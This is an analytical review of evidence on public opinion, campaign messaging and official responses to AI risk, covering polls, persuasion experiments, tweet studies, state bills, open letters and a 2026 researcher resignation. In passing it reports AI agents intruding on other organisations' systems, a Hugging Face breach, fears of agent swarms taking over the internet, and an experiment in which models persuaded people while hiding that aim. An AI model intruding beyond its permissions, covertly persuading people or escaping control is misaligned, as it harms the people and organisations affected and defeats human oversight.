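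Even if the incident persuades people who hear about it, many may never hear about it. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026. Yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll. The polls are not comparable enough to rule out a small change, but they show no sign of a large one.

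Conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In terms of the two-state game, they would accept restraint only if they could count on the rival to restrain itself too.

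This may help explain why Trump voters in the Politico poll that Goddard describes were so keen to keep the lead over China. The poll did not mention an agreement, and a few focus groups cannot show how many Trump voters would change their answer if it had. But a campaigner who expects people to raise China could reasonably test a message that proposes limits on both countries.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI, and participants did not believe much of it. The claims the firm lists from this script are about health, food, economic growth, energy and tutoring for children. None is about China, so participants may not have heard the most effective argument against the safety script.

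### An evening at Harvard

A talk gives campaigners much more time to make their case than a short message does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

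Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a move of one range among the seven offered, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The average estimate rose by only 6 points, and 61 per cent of attendees chose the same range both times.

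People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These results are hard to apply to other people because the audience was self-selected. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters who were asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. People who attend such a talk are probably more willing than most to take its argument seriously, so the 12-point rise among newcomers may not be typical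 of newcomers in general.

Kestin and Soares could match answers across the two surveys for only 89 of about 180 attendees, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second. If none of the other attendees changed their estimates, the average rise for the whole audience would be about 3 points.

The survey also had no control group. The event probably caused most of the change in people's answers, since little else is likely to have changed their views of AI within an hour or so. But some people may have given a higher figure because they felt the speaker or the rest of the audience expected it, though the survey's anonymity should have reduced this pressure. Kestin and Soares could have measured the event's effect better by randomly assigning some of the audience to a talk on another subject. They would have needed a later survey to see whether the change lasted.

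### From agreement to action

None of these tests measured whether people took any action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did measure this, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. Most talked with a model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and facial recognition. A control group talked with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling. To sign a petition afterwards, participants had to enter their name and email address.

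The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also increased people's stated support for them. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was statistically significant.

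The difference between changing attitudes and prompting action is clearest with factual information. In the first experiment, conversations full of facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive conversations, but raised signing by about the same amount (12 points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

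Hackenburg and colleagues think that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. A campaign that judges messages only by attitude change could therefore choose one that persuades sceptics who will never act over one that would get sympathisers to write to their representative. Since most Americans already want AI development to slow down, some campaigners might gain more by asking those people to do something specific than by warning everyone else.

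These results are too weak to support the phrase "no correlation", because the first experiment compared only 15 versions and the second only eight strategies. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

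Older research suggests that attitude tests are more useful than the two chatbot experiments imply. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared pairs of messages across 317 studies. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Two experiments are not enough to overturn that finding, and attitude tests remain a reasonable way for campaigners to discard bad messages. Campaigners would do better to count signatures or calls to Congress when choosing between good ones.

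The chatbot results may not carry over to human campaigns. Participants were paid for their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that so much attention would be easy to get elsewhere. A chatbot can also answer each person's doubts, which a video or leaflet cannot. Participants could sign straight after the conversation, and signing is much easier than attending a protest or changing one's vote. Campaigners could use chatbots themselves, but a group that warned about AI while secretly using it to persuade people would risk its credibility.

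### Everyday harms or catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should start with harms people already recognise, such as threats to jobs and children, and then link them to broader rules. They compare this to environmentalism, which brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They argue that public anger about teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. These rules could also reduce catastrophic risks.

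They acknowledge that the process could stop at age restrictions on chatbots or symbolic bans. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce race pressure, because even if every company has to check its users' ages, the first to build a more capable model still wins customers from its rivals. Requiring every company to pass the same safety tests before release would help more, since none could gain by skipping them. An age limit might even reduce demand for stricter rules if voters mistook it for a strong law.

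Safety tests that legislators introduce to protect children could also miss the dangers that worry safety researchers. Testers might examine how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager without checking whether it can break into computer networks. A rule that applies only at release would not cover accidents during a company's own tests, like the one that affected Hugging Face. A duty to report serious incidents would cover more of these cases, but people worried about chatbots and children have little reason to ask for it.

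Messages about jobs can draw attention even further from the AI race. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on survey experiments with more than 1,000 political videos. Videos that made populist attacks on the winners from AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. One promised a new job to anyone who lost theirs to AI, with protected income, health care and housing, and proposed making corporations and billionaires pay for it. Such a plan could help many people, but it would not make any company slow down. It might make a fast transition more acceptable to voters by compensating those who lose from it.

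Campaigners may be able to counter the argument about international competition by talking about jobs. In another Blue Rose Research survey, 58 per cent of Americans thought the government should prioritise helping workers displaced by AI, even if this limited technology companies' profits, while 20 per cent preferred incentives to outcompete the rest of the world. Among Trump voters, the figures were 50 and 24 per cent. However, the wording was weighted against the competitive option, because it said that companies might profit while eliminating American jobs.

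The best evidence for starting with everyday harms comes from the first round of the Engagious tests. Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If this holds for the wider public, campaigners can win support for rules on frontier developers without first convincing people that AI might kill them. But people who support six policies may be satisfied with the easiest one, so campaigners would still have to make clear which matter most.

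Campaigners can also use more than one kind of message. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, and the Engagious script covered jobs and children before catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues tested each message on its own, so their ranking does not show how well extinction would do later in a longer argument. A randomised experiment could compare single and combined messages by counting how many people sign a petition for safety tests on frontier models after reading about jobs, extinction or both.

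Messages about everyday harms are least useful for restraining a race between states. A country can protect its children from chatbots and help its displaced workers without an agreement with China, so voters who care only about those problems have no particular reason to demand a treaty. The conservative men in the Engagious groups had such a reason because they had thought about what would happen if only their own country held back.

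## Statistical studies of public attention and official response

Researchers can't randomly assign the public mood that Congress faces, as they can the messages in a survey experiment. To study whether officials respond to the public, they have mostly counted how often citizens and politicians mention a subject, then checked whether the two counts rise together and which one changes first.

### Three years of tweets about AI

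Schiff compared public, congressional and press attention to AI between 2017 and 2019, using about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets on AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keywords to identify the frames in each message. Words like "bias" and "privacy" counted as ethics, "growth" and "invest" as innovation, and "China" and "arms race" as competition. A message could have several frames or none.

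Comparing raw tweet counts would mislead, because talk about AI was growing everywhere and any two growing series look related. Schiff's first method, ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), mostly uses changes from one week to the next and allows for surges that carry over into the following week. It tests whether Congress tweeted more than expected in weeks when the public also tweeted more than expected.

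In a week when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent 1.49 more tweets about AI. Schiff gives their weekly average as 6.66, which makes the increase 22.4 per cent. That average is puzzling, since 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks is about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase about 16 per cent.

| Frame | Tweets by Congress | Weekly average | Extra tweets a week | Increase | p-value |
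|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All AI tweets | 1,477 | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 417 | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 413 | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 187 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public draws Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to ethics or international competition. If he is right, campaigns that get people talking about the AI race are unlikely to make Congress talk about it more.

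The competition result is too imprecise to show this. Members of Congress sent only about one tweet a week about competition, and in many weeks probably none. The p-value implies a plausible range for the true effect from a fall of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 25 per cent. Even if public attention had raised competition tweets by the same 22 per cent as AI tweets in general, a study of this size would have missed the effect about half the time. The contrast between ethics and innovation is also uncertain, because the plausible ranges for the two overlap almost completely.

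The competition frame also combines opposite messages, since it would include both a tweet that called for beating China and one that called an arms race reckless. A clear link between public and congressional tweets about competition would therefore not have shown whether Congress was hearing demands to speed up or slow down.

Schiff's descriptive figures are better evidence of where talk of an AI race came from. The share of Congress's AI tweets that were about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter in three years, while only 4 per cent of the public's AI tweets were about competition over the whole period. Schiff suggests that members of Congress may have relied on military and foreign-policy experts on this subject. If so, voters did not put the race with China on the agenda, and changing public opinion might not be enough to remove it.

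The share of AI tweets about ethics grew even faster in Congress, from almost nothing to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Someone other than the hashtag's users probably drove the growth in Congress. Specialist groups and journalists are obvious candidates, which gives some support to inside advocacy.

People who used the hashtag #AI were also unrepresentative of the public. Schiff notes that Twitter users who discuss politics tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than other Americans. Almost four times as many #AI tweets concerned innovation as ethics, whereas opinion polls find that most people are worried about AI.

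Finally, tweets are limited evidence of legislative action, because a member of Congress can tweet about AI without drafting a bill, voting for one or risking a donor's support. Only 291 members mentioned AI on Twitter during the three years.

### Moving together and moving first

The larger problem is that Schiff's main result compares public and congressional tweets from the same week, so it can't show whether the public or Congress tweeted first. When he tested whether public tweets predicted congressional tweets one, two or three weeks later, the effects shrank and were not statistically significant.

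He argues that influence ran mostly from the public to Congress, because a one-standard-deviation rise in congressional tweets went with only 2.4 per cent more public tweets. But a single correlation can produce both percentages. Suppose the correlation between the two series is 0.25, and that a standard deviation is 6 tweets for Congress and 3,000 for the public:

- A one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets goes with 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 more congressional tweets, or 22.5 per cent of 6.66.
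- A one-standard-deviation rise in congressional tweets goes with 0.25 × 3,000 = 750 more public tweets, or 2.4 per cent of the public's weekly average of 31,322.

The percentage is larger for Congress only because its small count varies more relative to its average. The p-values in the two directions are 0.003 and 0.002, about what one would expect if both regressions measured the same link.

A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws both public and official attention to a problem, could easily produce such a link. For example, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, members of Congress could learn about it without the public's tweets. Schiff acknowledges that his method leaves out such events, though he thinks few of them would reach Congress except through the media or the public.

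His second method, vector autoregression (VAR), deals with part of the problem. It predicts this week's tweets or articles from each group using the previous weeks' figures for all three groups. The public leads Congress in a statistical sense if the public's past tweets improve the forecast for Congress beyond what Congress's own past tweets and the newspaper's coverage can predict. Schiff found that the public accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional tweets, while Congress accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's.

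This is better evidence of direction, but it is hard to reconcile with the weak results for earlier weeks. In the version of VAR that Schiff used, the researcher must choose which group can move first within a week, and the method attributes any movement the groups share that week to the group chosen. The public's apparent lead may partly reflect this choice.

Even perfect data on timing would not settle who influenced whom. Politicians sometimes act on a public mood they expect, so voters can influence a decision made before the polls change. A researcher who relied on timing would then conclude that the politicians led, and would underestimate the public's influence.

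### Who leads Congress on other issues

*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) had much richer data, including all 651,116 original tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014. It tracked 46 political issues day by day, including gun violence, the minimum wage and immigration, but not AI. It also distinguished between the general public (a random sample of American Twitter users), the attentive public (followers of major news outlets) and each party's supporters (people who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none of the other party's).

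The researchers used a vector autoregression with seven daily lags to estimate what happens when a group's attention to an issue rises from zero to 10 per cent of its tweets for one day. The table shows how many percentage points of attention members of Congress add in total over the next 15 days.

| Group whose attention jumps | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
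| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | about 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Influence also ran the other way, but less strongly. The same jump among Republicans in Congress raised their supporters' attention by only 1.25 points.

Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators follow their supporters and rarely the general public. But the gap between 3 points and 2 is fairly small. The general public has little influence mainly because it pays so little attention to politics that jumps of this size are rare. This fits the polls in which voters rank AI near the bottom of their concerns.

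Schiff's finding of public influence is easier to reconcile with this study than the contrast he draws suggests. People who tweet about AI with a hashtag resemble an attentive public more than a random sample, and Barberá and colleagues found that attentive people have some influence. Their method has the same basic weakness as his, as they acknowledge, because a natural disaster or a court ruling can shift every group's attention at once.

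The most useful finding for campaigners is that legislators respond most to their own party's supporters. Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast, so a campaign that raises average national concern by persuading more Democrats might do little to win the Republican legislators' votes it needs.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares a survey of 524 local officials in 2022 with one of 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 per cent, which closed much of the gap between the parties.

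Chance alone cannot explain an 18-point increase, since the margin of error is about 6 points. The two surveys used different samples, though, so some of the change could come from who answered. It is unclear what changed officials' minds. The American public also grew more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, so officials may have followed their voters, or both groups may have tried ChatGPT and read the same news.

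Neither officials' support for specific policies nor their expectations about AI's effects changed significantly. They had become more willing to regulate but no clearer about what to do. In Kingdon's terms, this is a policy window, which either a group with a worked-out proposal or a company with a weak one could use.

### What happens when governments ask

Governments sometimes invite the public to comment on AI policy, which makes influence easier to trace because the comments and the resulting documents are both on record. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI in 2023 and received 510 submissions. In 2024, the United States received 326 comments on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Colombia heard from 73 people about a national AI roadmap. The paper reports that under 1 per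 cent of each population took part. The actual shares were far smaller, with the United States receiving about one comment for every million people.

The way the governments ran their consultations contributed a lot to the low turnout. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. None of the three advertised widely, although Australia held roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended. Australia's consultation coincided with the final report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, which may have encouraged people to respond.

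The governments also heard from very different groups. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments and 36 per cent of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, academics made up more than half of the respondents, and only one person was classed simply as an individual.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant contributions, but the roadmap does not identify them. The American report also does not explain how the comments affected it.

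The verdict on Australia seems too harsh. Its government published a summary of what people had said, matched concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group to help design safety rules. These steps fall short of a law, but they are a visible response. The American case is hard to judge. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency's report advised against restricting them for the time being. Neither that agreement nor the lack of an explanation shows whether the comments influenced officials.

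A consultation also measures public opinion less well than a poll does. Most people who answer a technical question about open models already care about it, and the anonymous Americans among them wanted fewer restrictions when most voters wanted stricter rules. Campaigners could change this balance fairly easily. When only 326 people and organisations comment, a group that brings in 300 thoughtful submissions nearly doubles the total, though officials may discount them if they look like copies of one letter.

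### Bills and votes since 2022

Researchers now have far more official action to study. DU-CAID, a tracker of state legislation, counted 64 core AI bills in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. It suggests that ChatGPT probably set off the first surge, but it is unclear whether legislators were responding to voters or to the product itself.

Bill counts are a rough measure because definitions of an AI bill vary. For 2025, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills, less than a third of DU-CAID's total. A memo from the Institute for Family Studies (2026) uses a broader count of 1,136, of which 136 became law and only 26 directly regulated AI companies. A study that treated every bill as a success for public pressure would mostly measure legislators' desire to appear active.

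Most later studies explain AI bills by looking at legislators and their states. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found less AI policymaking where unemployment and inflation were higher, and more support for consumer-protection bills among Democrats and liberals. Economic trouble may make AI a lower priority for legislators, much as concerns about rents and hospitals do for voters. If AI caused mass unemployment, legislatures might therefore spend less time regulating it, unless people blamed the technology. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff trace how state AI policymaking came to divide the parties after seeming bipartisan. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links bills from 2023–2025 to each state's political and structural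 conditions.

Comparing states could separate the effect of public pressure from that of national news. ChatGPT reached every state on the same day, so its release alone cannot explain why one legislature acted and another did not. Suppose concern about AI rose by 12 points in one state and 4 in another, and the number of safety bills introduced then rose by five in the first state and three in the second. Subtracting the second state's changes from the first's leaves two extra bills for eight extra points of concern, and removes the effect of national events that affected both equally. Researchers could check whether that pattern holds across many states and several years.

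To study whether senators' votes on AI follow public opinion, researchers would first need to know what people in each state think. A national poll of 1,000 adults includes only about two people from Wyoming. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) addresses this by estimating how opinion varies with traits such as age and education, then applying those estimates to each state's population. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) extends the method to combinations of opinions and compares the results with senators' votes on subjects other than AI. Where a senator's party was stronger among voters, the opinions of that party's supporters mattered more for predicting the senator's votes. Researchers could do the same for AI once Congress holds enough close votes on it. The Senate's 2025 vote to drop a moratorium on state AI laws is unsuitable because it passed 99–1, leaving almost no disagreement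 to explain.

States also copy each other. ACLU and CNTR (2026) analysed 1,804 state and federal bills and found that lawmakers often borrow and refine language from other bills. If ten legislatures adapt one model bill, a researcher who counts ten separate responses to voters will overestimate the evidence of public influence. Comparing the texts of bills would help to identify copies.

On the AI race, DeepSeek's release of R1, which showed Chinese progress, and the Hugging Face breach, which was a safety failure, offer a better test than Schiff's 187 tweets. Researchers could follow voters, legislators and the media day by day after each event, and separate calls to win the race from calls to restrain it. If legislators called for speed within hours of R1's release, before their supporters did, that would suggest the competition frame comes mainly from politicians rather than the public.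 If legislators said little about safety after the breach until their supporters raised it, campaigners would have better evidence that public pressure matters.

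## Open letters, resignations and calls to slow down

Researchers have to reconstruct individual cases to learn why a particular official acted, because counts of tweets and bills can't show that. Five public warnings about AI, from an open letter in March 2023 to a resignation in September 2026, are documented well enough to attempt this.

### How to trace a cause

Political scientists call this method process tracing. Suppose a minister announces compulsory safety tests for AI models two weeks after a famous open letter. A researcher would first check the order of events. If civil servants drafted the policy before the letter came out, the letter can't have prompted the draft, though it may have hurried the announcement. The researcher would then look for the minister's stated reasons. Politicians tend to give reasons that make them look good, so a private email from the time is better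 evidence than a speech. Finally, the researcher would look for other possible causes, such as an accident that month or a meeting with company heads.

A clue is strong evidence that a letter mattered if it would be unlikely without the letter's influence. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30 per cent chance that the letter influenced a minister. An influenced minister would quote it in a speech 60 per cent of the time, and an uninfluenced one would quote it 20 per cent of the time because the letter sounds authoritative. If the minister quotes it, the chance that it mattered rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56 per cent. If the minister doesn't quote it, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

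### Two warnings in 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Central to their case was the claim that the laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

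In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist claims, and called for a world summit on AI.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a much shorter warning. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement didn't mention a race or propose any policy, which probably made it easier for competitors to sign together.

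Eight days later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety, and in October he quoted the sentence in a speech. Private conversations may have prompted his decision and the statement may have helped him explain it, although the timing and his stated reasons seem to favour the statement as a cause. Sunak had met the heads of those three companies six days before the statement appeared, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The summit, at Bletchley Park in November, ended with a declaration that China and the United States signed, but the declaration did not limit what AI systems anyone could train.

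### Whether the public noticed

Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to see whether such warnings had reached the public. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare throughout. They peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025. Both they and searches for "AI suicide" then rose after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot.

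These data can make interest look smaller than it was. Google doesn't publish the number of searches, and it scales each chart so that the highest point is 100. If "AI suicide" reached 100 and "AI regulation" was 200 times rarer, the second line would look flat even if searches for regulation had doubled after the pause letter. Few people who heard about a proposed pause would search for "AI extinction", and those who understood the news on television had no need to search. Even so, one boy's death apparently led more people to search for regulation than two years of warnings from famous scientists did.

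Americans became more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023. Both warnings came during that period, but so did the spread of ChatGPT, which is at least as good an explanation.

### From a ban to a brake

The Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025, when its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement mentioned the companies' goal of building superintelligence but not the rivalry between them. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

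No government adopted the ban in the months that followed. The closest match was the bill from Sanders and Casar, almost a year later. Sanders's reasons for it, quoted in *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), were frightening stories about companies losing control of their systems and the companies' own admissions. The statement may have helped indirectly, by making an odd alliance look normal. In September 2026 Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Bannon, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But it is possible that both men already distrusted the industry and would have attended without the statement.

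The next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from employees of AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatures and had 1,324 a few days later, by Willison's (2026) count. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case AI systems began designing their successors faster than people could follow. They did not ask any company to slow down.

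The signatories asked a government for help because AI companies were racing each other. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that the laboratories wanted someone neutral to check that everyone was slowing down at once. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a stronger comment from one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

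In early August, soon after the letter, the US government began a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. The policy did not originate with the letter. President Trump had already called for a voluntary framework in a June executive order, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

Officials had also started restricting models well before July, and the models' dangerous capabilities explain their interventions better than any open letter does. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, apparently because its hacking ability might fall into the wrong hands. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July such fears had led the administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, although it publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI".

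The letter may have resulted partly from contact with the White House. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. It adds that he had discussed tools for pacing development with the White House. A petition like this takes the form of outside advocacy, but much of its influence, if it has any, probably comes from who signed it and whom they can contact directly.

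### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

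Coxon asked for little in the post. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon was clearer the next day on Fox News, where he said that countries had no choice but to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous, but by then many of the people who had seen the post would have stopped paying attention. The Daily Wire reproduces the remark in an article hostile to what it calls AI hysteria.

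Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how far the warnings spread. Newton gives later figures for Coxon and for Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who publicly agreed with Coxon.

| Post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---:|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
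| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 159 million in about two days |
| Evan Hubinger agrees with Coxon | September 2026 | 41 million |

These figures are the closest we have for September 2026 to the earlier search data, but they measure something different. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so one person can account for several views. The number of people who saw Coxon's post must be well below 159 million, and many of them will have scrolled past it.

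Leike's message was nearly the same as Coxon's, so the difference in reach probably has more to do with timing and publicity than with the argument. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centres, which became majority opposition in February and March 2026. He also describes availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the Hugging Face breach had already made people receptive. He adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to promote it. Lambert considers this normal practice rather than a mass campaign, and doubts that anyone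 involved expected such a reaction.

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. But several official steps that seem to follow from Coxon's post began before it. Sanders had already announced his bill, and on 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws had published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which opens with the race between laboratories and then cites reports of AI agents hacking companies.

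So Coxon's post probably hastened decisions that the summer's incidents had already made likely. It had no obvious effect on the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast, which was almost the same in late September as in February.

### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk endorsed it an hour later, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had followed by that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

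Coxon may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, but he probably didn't change Amodei's mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and gave the Hugging Face breach as his main example. He worried that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

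The companies' most concrete promise was to let outside evaluators work inside them. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, and that under Amodei's plan the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Outsiders can check whether that happens, but they can't easily check whether the companies have slowed down. Altman said progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could otherwise be, and nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without its promise.

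Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only so far, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies if those companies gave up more than their lead. The lead therefore limits the total slowdown. Suppose the American companies are nine months ahead and slow down so that a year's progress takes 15 months. If the Chinese projects keep their old pace, the Americans lose three months of their lead every 15 months and use it up in less than four years. The plan therefore eventually needs an agreement with China, even if its first steps do not.

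### The White House and the courts

The next day, President Trump rejected the company heads' call for a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but did not name any. His main reason was the competition with China, which companies had often cited when asking for fewer rules.

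David Sacks, by then a former White House official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. His dare assumes that each company could safely slow down alone. In the two-player game, a player who prefers mutual restraint still races when it expects the other to race. A sincere company and a cynical one would both refuse to go first, so a refusal doesn't show which kind a company is.

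Even slowing down together may be legally risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. US antitrust law generally punishes agreements, and rivals who say similar things have not necessarily made one. But a slowdown that each company could rely on, with shared limits and checks on one another, would look more like an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

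### Pressure from insiders and from voters

A warning can work by persuading powerful people directly or by making them worry about voters. In 2023 direct persuasion seems to have mattered more. Sunak met company heads before the statement on extinction appeared, and search data suggest that few people were looking for new rules.

The evidence for September 2026 is more mixed. Berkowitz writes that 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators suddenly realized they could gain politically by cracking down on AI, and that some begged the Speaker to keep the House in session. He suggests that company heads put safety first partly to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, voters influenced the companies before the election. Lambert similarly suspects that many politicians were taking up an issue they could see gaining prominence.

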